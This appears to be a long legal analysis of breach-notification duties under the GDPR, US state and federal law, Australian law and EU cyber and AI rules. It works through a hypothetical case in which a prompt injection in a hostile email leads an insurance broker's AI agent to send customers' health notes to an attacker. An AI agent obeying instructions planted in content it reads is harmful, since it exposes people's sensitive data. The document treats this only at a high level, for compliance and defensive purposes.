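In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 33 as part of the Digital Omnibus. A controller would have to notify the regulator only of a breach likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The duty to tell the people affected already has that threshold, so the same breaches would trigger both duties.

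The EDPB and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor backed the proposed higher threshold and longer deadline in a joint opinion in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a presentation on the negotiations. Their support is not very surprising, since regulators receive many notifications of minor incidents.

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, accepted the higher threshold in their drafts but hesitated over the deadline. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the Council presidency, which chairs the talks, explains that earlier drafts had kept 72 hours on the reasoning that regulators should hear of breaches sooner if only high-risk ones had to be reported. The presidency then moved to 96 hours because several governments wanted more simplification.

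The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The position keeps the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). It also replaces the Commission's single EU portal for reporting incidents with a national portal in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has its own position, which will be in February 2027 according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The current rules apply until the two agree on a text and it takes effect. The package would not change UK law.

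The broker would still have to report under the proposal, because health notes on 1,200 people went to an attacker. An extra 24 hours would move its deadline to 10 a.m. on day 23, which is still a day before the access records arrive, so it would need to notify in phases anyway. The answer changes if the facts are a little different:

| What the broker finds | Notify the DPC today? | Notify the DPC under the proposal? | Tell the customers? |
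|---|---|---|---|
| Health notes left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only names and contact details left | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Something left, and the agent could open health notes | Yes | Probably, but open to argument | Probably, but open to argument |
| A filter stopped the transfer | Probably not | No | No |

For AI agents, the most important case is the one where nobody knows what leaked, since vendors' logs may well be incomplete. At present a deployer must notify the DPC unless a risk is unlikely, so missing logs count against it. Under the proposal it would have to notify only if a high risk is likely, and a deployer with poor logs could say it has no particular reason to think one is. The example of the employment agency suggests that the EDPB would reject this argument where sensitive data were within reach. But the DPC would first have to find out about the leak. Today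 it can read a notification, disagree with the deployer's assessment and order the deployer to tell the customers. Under the new rule, a deployer that wrongly rated a breach as less than high-risk would tell neither the DPC nor the customers, and the DPC might discover the mistake only through a complaint or an inspection.

The Council's drafts offer some protection against this. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the duties to assess the risk of each breach individually and to document it. It also requires the EDPB to publish one list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to result in a high risk and another of circumstances in which it is not, and to review both at least every three years. If the high-risk list included leaks by an agent that had access to sensitive files and kept no record of what it sent, most of the uncertainty in the third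 row of the table would disappear.

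## Do breach laws in the United States and Australia reach such leaks?

All 1,200 of the broker's customers will hear about the leak because of the GDPR, including the 150 who live in California. US law may impose further duties towards those 150. The United States has no general federal breach notification law. Each state has its own statute, and federal rules add duties for certain organizations, such as hospitals and lenders. Any further duties therefore depend on where a customer lives and what kind of information leaked.

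California's statute, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, applies to a business that "conducts business in California" and owns or licenses computerised personal information. Selling insurance to 150 California residents very probably counts as conducting business there. A broker could dispute this if those customers had all bought their policies in Ireland and later moved to Los Angeles, but it would be taking a legal risk to save the cost of sending 150 letters.

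The broker's main argument in Europe, that nobody breached its security, is even weaker in California. The state's statute, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "breach of the security of the system" as an "unauthorized acquisition" of data that compromises the data's security, confidentiality or integrity, and does not separately require that an access control failed. If a stranger received the files without authority, the AI agent's valid login hardly matters.

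The statute's exception for good-faith acquisition would not protect the broker. Under it, good-faith acquisition of data by "an employee or agent" for the business's own purposes is not a breach, but "agent" here most likely has its ordinary legal meaning of someone with authority to act for another. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that AI agents do not cleanly meet the common law's requirements for that role, though it was writing about Canadian law. Even if a Californian court decided that an AI agent qualified, the exception does not apply when a further unauthorised disclosure follows, and here the agent passed the data to an attacker.

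### Acquisition and access

California requires a business to notify residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their information, or when the business reasonably believes this has happened. New York's statute is wider because it covers "unauthorized access to or acquisition of" data (New York State Senate, *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information*, 2025). New York added access in 2019 and was the fifth state to define a breach that way, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Alabama is among the states that still require acquisition, according to a chart by Perkins Coie (2025).

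The difference between access and acquisition matters less for prompt injection than for ordinary hacking. A hacker may look around a database without copying anything, but a prompt injection attacker usually sees nothing until the agent sends the data out, so a completed leak is both access and acquisition.

The two kinds of statute can still lead to different results when the leak is incomplete or badly recorded. Suppose a filter blocks the transfer after the agent has collected the files. In California there is no breach, since no unauthorised person acquired anything. In New York a business deciding whether there was access may consider signs that an unauthorised person "viewed, communicated with, used, or altered" the information. The attacker viewed nothing, so there was probably no access. But the attacker arguably "used" the files by directing the agent to them, and no court appears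 to have considered the point.

If there were no filter and the vendor kept no record of outbound requests, the broker would know only that its agent read a hostile email and then opened customer files. New York lists a stolen device, evidence of downloading or copying, and reports of identity theft among the signs of acquisition. An agent leak may leave none of these on the broker's systems. A New York business could still have to notify because of access, whereas a Californian one could say it had no particular reason to believe anyone had acquired the data.

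The broker, by contrast, has good reason to believe that the attacker acquired the 1,200 files, because its agent contacted an unknown address within minutes of opening them. California law does not require proof that the files were acquired.

A California bill from the 2021–22 session, which LegiPlex reproduces, proposed the wider wording "acquired or accessed" for the state's breach statute on public agencies. The parallel statute for businesses still requires acquisition, even after its amendment in 2025.

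### Which data count

The GDPR protects any information about an identifiable person, while American state statutes mostly protect short lists of data useful for fraud, with some additions. California's statute covers a leak that includes a person's last name and first name or initial, together with at least one listed item. The listed items include a social security number, a government identity number, a financial account number with its access code, medical information, health insurance information, and certain biometric and genetic data. The statute also covers an email address or username leaked with a password that opens an online account, even without a name.

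New York's list is similar, but it does not insist on a name. Any information that can identify the person is enough when it leaks with a listed item. For the broker's customers, the results would be as follows:

| What leaked about a customer | Notice in California? | Notice in New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email and postal address | No | No |
| Name and a note about a back operation | Yes | Yes |
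| Email address and the same note, but no name | Probably not | Probably |
| Name and car insurance policy number | No | No |
| Name and health insurance policy number | Yes | Yes |
| Email address and the password to an online account | Yes | Yes |

(The third row might change in California if the email address spells out the customer's first and last name.)

For the 150 Californians, the answer depends on the health notes. California's definition of medical information covers a person's past health, any physical or mental condition, and treatment or diagnosis by a "health care professional". The broker would have only a weak argument that a claims handler's note of what a customer said on the phone falls outside this definition because it did not come from a professional. On the natural reading, that requirement applies only to treatment and diagnosis, and a bad back is a physical condition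 regardless of who records it.

The test applies person by person, so if only 60 of the 150 files contained health notes or other listed data, the California statute would require 60 letters. As under the GDPR, the broker should assume that everything in the files the agent opened has leaked.

The same leak might not require notice in another state. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, found that only 24 of the 51 explicitly cover medical information. In December 2024, New York's governor signed an amendment adding medical information to the state's general breach statute, and it took effect on 21 March 2025, according to the National Law Review. Before then, a leak of New Yorkers' names and health notes would not have required notice under that statute.

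### Harm and encryption

Some state statutes require notice only if a leak poses a "material" or "significant" risk of harm, as *A Legal Guide to PRIVACY AND DATA SECURITY 2026* (2026) notes. Alabama, for example, requires it only if substantial harm is reasonably likely. California has no such threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California*, so the broker does not need to predict what the attacker will do with a note about a back operation.

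New York has only a narrow exception. A business need not notify people if someone with permission to see the data disclosed it inadvertently and misuse or financial harm is unlikely. For leaked login details, the business must also consider emotional harm. It must record its conclusion in writing, keep the record for five years and, if more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, send it to the state attorney general within ten days.

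That exception could cover a chatbot that mistakenly shows one customer another's claim, if "persons authorized to access" can include an employee who set up the chatbot. It does not suit a prompt injection, because even if the broker disclosed the data inadvertently, an attacker planned the disclosure, probably to misuse the data.

Encryption is little help to deployers either. Both states exempt encrypted data unless the key has leaked too, or the business reasonably believes it has. The exemption works well for a stolen encrypted laptop, but it doesn't help the broker, whose agent sends out plain text.

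### California's 30 days

California used to require businesses to notify people "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". An amendment replaced this standard with a limit of 30 calendar days from the discovery or notification of the breach (GovBuddy, *SB 446*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 3 October 2025, and it applies from January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 446* (2025), had called the old law insufficient.

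Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which supported the bill, examined Californian notifications from 2020 to 2025 for which it knew both dates and found that only about 10% would have met a 30-day limit. This figure somewhat overstates companies' delays because it seems to count from the date of the breach, while the new limit runs from discovery, which is often much later.

The broker learned of the leak on day 19, so it has 30 days, until day 49, to notify the Californians. A business may take longer if law enforcement needs it to, or "as necessary to determine the scope of the breach" and restore the system. A deployer with poor logs might try to use the second ground to delay for months. The broker could not use it for long, because it has had the list of 1,200 customers since day 24. New York also sets a limit of 30 days from discovery, but allows delay only for law enforcement.

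If the broker writes to its customers promptly under the GDPR, it will meet the Californian deadline with weeks to spare. California also requires the letter to have the title "Notice of Data Breach", set headings such as "What Happened?" and type of at least 10 points. An email is enough only if it complies with the federal law on electronic records, which generally requires the customer's agreement to receive such notices electronically, so the broker may have to post 150 paper letters. It does not have to offer free identity theft protection, because California requires that only for leaks of social security and government identity numbers.

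It also does not have to tell any Californian authority. A business must send the attorney general a sample letter only if it notifies more than 500 residents, and it must do so within 15 days of notifying them. In New York, a business that notifies even one resident must also tell the attorney general, the department of state and the state police.

### Health data under federal law

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. It wouldn't normally cover an Irish insurance broker. But suppose a clinic in Ohio uses the same agent and loses the same kind of notes about 1,200 patients.

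The clinic starts from a worse position than a business under California's statute. Under the rule in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), any acquisition, access, use or disclosure that HIPAA's privacy rules do not permit counts as a breach, unless the clinic demonstrates a "low probability" that the information was compromised. It has to assess at least four factors:

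- **The information.** A name beside a diagnosis is both sensitive and easy to link to a person.
- **The recipient.** An unknown attacker is about as bad as possible, whereas another hospital with its own duty of confidentiality would be reassuring.
- **Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it.** Logs without content cannot show that nobody did.
- **Mitigation.** The clinic can switch off the agent, but it can't get a credible promise of deletion from a stranger.

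The clinic would have to notify. Bush and Gray go further in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, writing that a prompt injection that leaks electronic health information "is a HIPAA breach". That is right for almost any successful attack, but a clinic can rebut the presumption of a breach. A clinic whose filter stopped the transfer, and which kept the filter's records, would have a good case. A clinic whose data went only to a researcher who promptly deleted it might also have one.

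HIPAA places the burden of proof on the clinic, so missing logs count against it. The clinic must tell patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. That period can start before anyone at the clinic knows of the breach, because the breach counts as discovered on the day the clinic would have known of it with reasonable diligence. With 1,200 patients affected, the clinic must also notify the federal health department at the same time and, if more than 500 of those patients live in one state, the local media. If fewer than 500 patients were affected, it could report to the department once a year.

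Many health apps are outside HIPAA, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, covers them under its *Health Breach Notification Rule*. The rule applies to companies that keep personal health records for consumers, including the makers of many fitness and symptom trackers. It defines a breach as the acquisition of health information without the individual's authorisation. The FTC said in 2021 that a breach is "not limited to cybersecurity intrusions or nefarious behavior". It amended the definition in 2024 to expressly include acquisition through "an unauthorized disclosure", according to the law firm Wyrick Robbins.

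The FTC's first case under the rule involved no intruder. GoodRx, which sells discounts on prescription drugs, had promised users that it would never share their health information with advertisers. According to the FTC, it then sent details of their medications and conditions to companies including Facebook and Google. In August 2019 it compiled lists of people who had bought certain drugs, such as heart medicines, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them advertisements. In 2023 it agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to notify users, the FTC and the media. Later that year the maker of Premom, an ovulation tracker, agreed to pay $100,000 in a similar case.

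Under the GDPR, this kind of sharing would probably be unlawful processing but not a personal data breach, because GoodRx intended it. The FTC's rule therefore covers more than the GDPR here. An app whose agent sends a user's symptoms to an attacker would be an easier case than GoodRx, because nobody could claim that the user had agreed to it in a privacy policy. Both companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's reading of the earlier wording in either case.

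### Lenders and listed companies

The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and car dealers that arrange loans. Most of it concerns the security they must have. Since May 2024 it has also required them to tell the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired unencrypted information about at least 500 customers without those customers' authorisation. The rule presumes that unauthorised access led to acquisition unless the business has reliable evidence that it did not. (The FTC's health rule contains the same presumption.)

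The Safeguards Rule covers almost any non-public information about a customer, not just a short list of data types, so a lender whose agent leaked only names and contact details might have to report the leak to the FTC. But the rule does not require the lender to tell the customers. Congress left insurance businesses to state regulators, so even an American insurance broker would not report to the FTC.

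State laws often exempt organisations that fall under these federal regimes. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 42 jurisdictions that exempt financial institutions complying with the federal financial privacy statute, and 33 that exempt organisations under HIPAA. It objects that federal bank regulators do not publish the reports they receive, so the public may never hear about a breach at a bank.

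Listed companies in the United States also have a duty to their investors. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, requires them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

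The SEC's definition of an incident fits leaks by agents quite well. It covers unauthorised events on systems the company uses as well as those it owns, so it can include an agent on a vendor's servers. It also applies to any information on those systems, personal or not. A large insurer would probably not have to disclose the loss of 1,200 customers' notes, but it might have to disclose that an agent had leaked plans for a merger.

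### Australia's test

The breach notification rules in Australia's Privacy Act cover unauthorised access to personal information, unauthorised disclosure of it, and loss of it that is likely to lead to either. The organisation must notify if a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm to at least one of the people concerned is likely. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, interprets "likely" as more probable than not. Serious harm can be financial, physical, psychological or reputational.

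Australia, like Europe, defines personal information broadly, with no closed list of fields. The kind of data matters when the organisation then assesses harm. Under the Act, it must consider how sensitive the information is, what protected it, and who has obtained or could obtain it. If the broker also did business in Australia and had customers there, leaked health notes in an attacker's hands would very probably meet the test, but names and email addresses alone probably would not.

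An organisation that only suspects such a breach must investigate, and must take all reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe a notifiable breach has happened, it must tell the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. It does not have to notify them if it acts quickly enough to make serious harm unlikely, for instance by recovering the data before anyone reads it.

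Using one harm threshold for notifying both the regulator and the public resembles what the Digital Omnibus would introduce in the EU. It has the same weakness where logs are poor, although the duty to investigate suspected breaches reduces the problem somewhat.

The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Trigger | Data covered | Harm threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unauthorised acquisition | Name plus a listed item, or login details | None | 30 days from discovery, with some delays allowed |
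| New York | Unauthorised access or acquisition | Identifying information plus a listed item, or login details | None, except for some inadvertent disclosures | 30 days from discovery |
| HIPAA | Acquisition, access, use or disclosure against the privacy rules | Health information held by providers, insurers and their contractors | Notify unless there is a low probability of compromise | At most 60 days from discovery |
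| FTC health rule | Acquisition without the individual's authorisation | Personal health records outside HIPAA | None | At most 60 days from discovery |
| Safeguards Rule | Acquisition without the customer's authorisation | Unencrypted information on 500 or more customers | None | 30 days from discovery, to the FTC only |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Unauthorised event on company systems | Any information | Material to investors | Four business days after the company finds it material |
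| Australia | Unauthorised access or disclosure, or loss | Any personal information | Serious harm likely | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion |

### Do AI incidents fall into a gap?

Some lawyers think these statutes were not made for attacks on AI systems. Gold (2026), in *A new day has dawned*, argues that such an attack "may not involve the compromise of personal information in any recognizable statutory sense". His main example is a credit-scoring model that an attacker has corrupted to misjudge one group of people. Those people are harmed, but no one has acquired a record about them. He makes a similar point about attackers who copy a model by sending it thousands of queries.

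Gold is probably right about those two examples, at least under the American statutes. His argument does not extend to the broker's leak, where an attacker received files about named customers. Prompt injection is a new way to obtain data, but duties under the statutes depend mostly on who obtained what. Shumaker, another law firm, therefore warns clients that they may have to give notice if a manipulated agent discloses personal information.

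The courts have not yet decided a notification case about an AI agent, but one ruling on a related subject suggests that they will apply existing law. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) discusses Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with their consent after Amazon had forbidden it. The court applied the ordinary statutes on unauthorised computer access and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird also point to a new Californian law that generally stops defendants from escaping civil liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the law concerns breach notification, but they indirectly suggest that a deployer would probably not get far by blaming its agent for a leak.

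Gold makes a stronger point about evidence. He says that investigators of an ordinary breach can usually count or estimate the records involved, while the scope of an AI incident may be unclear. After a prompt injection, the only useful records may be the vendor's, as in the ShadowLeak demonstration. *AI-Enabled Cyber Intrusions* (Ilan, Mukhi and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises companies to insist on vendor logs that show who did what, when and why. Without such logs, a Californian deployer might honestly have no reasonable belief that anyone acquired the data, and so no duty to notify. HIPAA largely avoids this problem by making the organisation prove that a breach did not occur.

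The other gap comes from the short list of protected data, which long predates AI agents. It may matter more now, because an agent with access to a mailbox can leak whatever people write in emails, whereas a stolen customer database often contains the fields on the list. An email about someone's divorce or redundancy would be personal data in Ireland and Australia, but in California its loss would require notice only if the email also contained something on the list, such as a diagnosis or a password.

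## Who must act when deployer, agent vendor and model provider are different companies?

The broker is responsible for any required notification, but other companies hold most of the evidence. Under the GDPR, the vendor and the model provider normally don't have to notify the DPC or the customers about the broker's leak. They may have to warn and help the broker, depending on their roles, which depend on how the broker obtained the agent.

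The AEPD suggests working out the roles by asking who would do what if the organisation did the same job without an agent. The answer can differ for each outside service the agent uses, so the controller has to map where the data go and document each company's role.

### An agent on the broker's own servers

If the broker runs both the agent software and a downloaded language model on its own servers, no other company handles the customers' data, and the AEPD sees no further roles to analyse. The software's developer only supplied a tool, so it isn't a processor and has no GDPR duty to warn the broker of anything. The broker also controls all the logs, which would have avoided much of its difficulty on day 19.

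Most agents do not run entirely on the deployer's servers. Often the agent software runs there but sends each request to a model hosted by the model provider. These requests contain whatever the agent has just read, including customers' files, so the model provider is the deployer's processor and the deployer needs a contract with it.

The agent will probably also call other services. A website that only returns share prices, and cannot link the request to a user, has no role under data protection law. A translation service that receives a customer's letter is a processor. An insurer that receives a claim is normally a controller in its own right, just as it would be if an employee had sent the form. If the insurer later loses the claim data, the insurer has to notify.

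An agent may accept a website's terms to finish a task, which can lengthen this chain without anyone at the broker deciding to. The AEPD therefore warns against letting agents give consent automatically without some control.

### A hosted agent

The broker bought its agent as a service, so the vendor is its processor and the model provider the vendor chose is a sub-processor. The AEPD expects the controller to make the same checks on a bought-in agent as on one it built itself, and to check the sub-processors too.

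The AEPD accepts that it can be lawful for the vendor to use customers' emails for its own purposes, such as retraining a model. But the vendor would then be a controller for that use, with its own duties to notify if an attacker stole its training copy.

The broker remains responsible even when it buys the service from another company. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, accepts that developers and deployers don't fully control what an agent does. But it holds organisations responsible for the agent's use of personal information, noting that they still control whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to tolerate. The ICO also expects suppliers to make sure that an agent suits the customer's tasks before they sell it. Ticketmaster, however, tried and failed to blame its supplier for an earlier breach.

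### An agent that nobody approved

A claims handler might instead connect a work mailbox to an agent through a personal account, without asking anyone. The AEPD calls this "BYOAgentic", for "build your own", and attributes it to tools that are so easy to set up that users overlook the consequences. The ICO says staff may also create an agent for a single task and delete it immediately afterwards, which leaves the organisation's data protection officer with little to supervise.

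The broker is very probably still the controller, since the employee was using the agent to answer the broker's customers. If the employee had been copying files for a side business, the employee would be the controller for that use. The AEPD warns against shifting all the responsibility onto an agent's user when the real problem is how the organisation set up its processing. A regulator would probably not accept a broker blaming the employee if the broker had let any application connect to its mail system.

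When an employee uses an unapproved agent, the broker also has no contract with the vendor. If the vendor acted as a processor, the GDPR would require one, and its absence would be a separate infringement. The vendor's terms are with the employee, and the vendor may not know that the broker exists. If it discovers a leak, it will write to the employee's personal address. The employee has broken company rules and has a strong reason not to report the leak, so the broker might first hear about it from a customer. The DPC might then ask whether the broker should have known earlier, as it did in the Twitter case.

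### What the contract must cover

Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and it requires a binding written contract. The vendor must process data only on the broker's documented instructions and keep the data secure. It must also help the broker with security and breach notification, and provide the information the broker needs to check compliance, including through audits. The vendor needs the broker's authorisation to bring in a model provider. It must impose the same data protection duties on the provider and remains fully liable to the broker if the provider fails to meet them. The UK GDPR has the same rules.

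The hostile email was not an instruction from the broker, so the agent processed data outside the broker's instructions. The better view is that the vendor still remains a processor and has to answer questions about its security. Under Article 28(10), a processor counts as a controller if it determines the purposes and means of processing in breach of the GDPR, but the vendor determined neither, since its software followed an attacker's instructions.

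A small broker will rarely be able to negotiate these terms. The AEPD says that contracts for online services often don't conform to local law, and that suppliers change the terms unilaterally and sometimes alter the service without notice. It wants controllers to review the terms at purchase and throughout the agent's life, and suggests that an AI agent could track the changes.

The definition of an incident deserves the most attention. If a vendor promises notice only when its own security is breached, it could argue that an attack through the customer's mailbox doesn't count. A term that makes customers responsible for the content they connect to the agent would strengthen this argument. Neither term can remove the vendor's duty under the GDPR, but a vendor relying on its contract may still not notify the customer. A better clause would expressly cover any disclosure of customer data caused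 by instructions in outside content, set a notice deadline in hours, and require the vendor to preserve its logs.

### The vendor's duty to warn

Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach. This duty has no exception for minor breaches. The EDPB considers that the processor only needs to establish that a breach has occurred, because judging the risk is the controller's job. It recommends that the processor send a prompt first notice and supply the details in phases. A vendor whose flaw exposed the data of 300 customers must notify each one. The broker can authorise the vendor to notify the DPC on its behalf, but the broker stays legally responsible.

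Article 33(2) sets no number of hours, so delays can add up along the chain. Suppose the contracts give the model provider 48 hours to notify the vendor, and the vendor another 48 hours to notify the broker. If the model provider discovers the leak on day 15 and both companies use their full 48 hours, the broker hears on day 19, four days after the discovery, though neither company has broken its contract. One could well call that delay undue, since forwarding a message takes minutes. California's breach statute is stricter, requiring a business that maintains data for someone else to notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach.

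### Repairs without notice

A vendor that finds and fixes a flaw may have no breach to report. Microsoft disclosed the EchoLeak flaw after fixing it, but another vendor could fix a similar flaw and tell no one. That vendor would probably not infringe Article 33(2) if it knew of no actual leak.

This arrangement is weak because only the vendor can tell whether the flaw led to a leak. The vendor must warn the broker if it searches its logs and finds that someone attacked the broker, but it may never become aware of a breach if it repairs the flaw without searching. The broker then has no reason to check its own records from the months when the flaw was open. The broker could argue that a vendor that avoids searching has failed in its own security duty, but only if the broker learns about the repair.

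A deployer can ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to report every security fix affecting the deployer's data, including the dates the flaw was open. The AEPD also recommends repeatable tests that compare an agent's current results with results known to be correct. These tests might show that the vendor has changed something, but not why. The AEPD considers a service's history of breaches and incidents a critical part of assessing it, but that history is hard to assess when the vendor never publishes its incidents.

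### When only the model provider has the logs

The model provider may have the content that is missing from the vendor's logs. When an agent sends data to an address, the language model usually writes the request first, including the data. If the model provider keeps records of its model's inputs and outputs, they could show which customers' notes the agent sent.

The AEPD describes such logs mainly as a danger. A model that serves several purposes can collect the prompts and answers from all of them, including details about people unrelated to the task, and the risk grows when an outside company runs the model. A privacy-conscious vendor might therefore pay for a service that keeps no logs. This is good for customers unless there is a leak, in which case the broker may be unable to rule out that any file the agent opened was exposed.

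The broker has no contract with the model provider, so it has to request any logs through the vendor. Article 28 supports the request, because the vendor must help with breach notification and must impose its own data protection duties on the model provider. But the vendor only has to help as far as the information available to it allows, and Article 28 does not require anyone to keep a log of content. If the model provider deletes its logs after 30 days, a broker that hears of the leak 19 days after it happened has 11 days to get them. It should ask the vendor that same day to have the model provider preserve them.

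### Reporting duties outside the GDPR

Several other EU laws require reports directly from vendors, model providers or particular industries:

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72 hours, then a final report | 11 September 2026 |
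| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services | Significant incidents | National response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National laws, due by October 2024 |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial businesses | Major technology-related incidents | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it, then two further reports | 17 January 2025 |
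| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | Usually at most 15 days after becoming aware | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

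None of these reports replaces the broker's notification to the DPC.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for products with software in them. Its design rules apply from December 2027, but its reporting duties already cover products on sale today, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If the problem is in another company's component, the maker of the final product must report once it confirms that its product is affected. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations that steward open-source software must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing a product. This could matter for agents that companies assemble from open-source components.

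A manufacturer files one report through an online platform. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which is the most useful requirement for a deployer.

The CRA does much less about flaws that vendors fix quietly. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, and TechTarget notes that this excludes flaws patched before anyone exploited them. A vendor that fixed a flaw like EchoLeak before then would have no actively exploited vulnerability to report. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, which will partly address this.

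Many agents may fall outside the CRA. Software that runs remotely for its users is usually not a product under the Act, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* says the Act covers an app or browser extension that the user installs, but generally not a web application that the user reaches only through a browser.

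But a cloud service can count as part of an installed product. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* gives three conditions: the service processes data remotely, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development. Schutzwerk stresses that any function counts. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026), published before the final guidance, referred more narrowly to the product's core functions.

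If the broker's agent comes with a desktop mail program that relies on the vendor's servers to write replies, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) probably covers both the program and the servers. If the broker's staff only use the agent through a web page, the CRA probably covers neither the page nor the servers, even though the leak would be the same.

### NIS2 and DORA

DLA Piper points out that other cybersecurity laws already cover hosted services, chiefly NIS2, a directive on the security of important organisations. NIS2 covers cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet. Under the detailed EU rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if a suspected malicious action has compromised the confidentiality of customers' data. The broker's leak would very likely qualify, so the broker's vendor would have to send the first warning within 24 hours of becoming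 aware of it.

However, NIS2 generally exempts cloud companies with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of €10 million or less. A startup that sells a browser-based agent could therefore be outside the CRA because it sells a service, and outside NIS2 because it is small. Many new agent vendors may well be in this position. As a directive, NIS2 also takes effect through national laws, and several countries, including Ireland, missed the deadline for passing theirs.

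Even where NIS2 applies, incident reports go to cybersecurity authorities. A vendor must also tell its customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents that are likely to disrupt the service. A file leak may not qualify if the agent continues to answer email normally.

DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial businesses, puts the reporting duty on the deployer. It covers insurance brokers only if they are larger than a medium-sized enterprise, which broadly means 250 staff or more, so a broker with 40,000 customers is probably exempt. A large insurer with the same agent would have to decide within hours whether its leak was "major". A leak can count as major if it involves malicious and unauthorised access to systems behind a critical service, and that access may lead to data loss. The insurer might argue that the access was authorised because the agent had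 authority to open the files.

DORA also strengthens the insurer's position against its vendor, because the contract must oblige the vendor to help with an incident for free or at a price agreed in advance. Article 28 of the GDPR requires help too, but does not specify who pays.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the company that developed a high-risk AI system or sells it under its own name (the "provider") must report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health and violations of fundamental rights, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a large leak of health notes could qualify. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives privacy violations as an example of a reportable incident in financial services.

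The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It does not list Article 73, on incident reporting, among the postponed provisions, which suggests that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers practically no systems until the classification rules apply. Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the delayed duties when legislators agreed on the change.

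The broker's agent would probably not be high-risk even then, because it answers questions about policies. An agent would be high-risk if it assessed people's risk or set their premiums for life or health insurance. The report would normally go to a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the report would go to the AI Office instead if the same company or group made both the agent and its model.

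Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, have a separate duty under Article 55. It already applies, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that enforcement has begun. The Commission published a reporting template for these providers in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A leak from one broker's mailbox would be fairly minor by Article 55's standards, and the model provider might never learn of it.

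The July amendments could eventually make the model provider's logs easier to obtain. The new wording of Article 25(4), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and other help it will give. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. An agent vendor could use such an agreement to secure access to logs after an incident, but the right would belong to the vendor, so the deployer would still have to ask the vendor for them.

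## What level of security does the law demand?

Whether the broker broke the law by letting the leak happen depends mainly on Articles 5(1)(f), 25 and 32 of the GDPR. They require "appropriate" security measures, and none mentions AI agents. A dispute over a prompt injection will therefore mostly be about what was appropriate for this agent, with these files, at the time.

### Three overlapping duties

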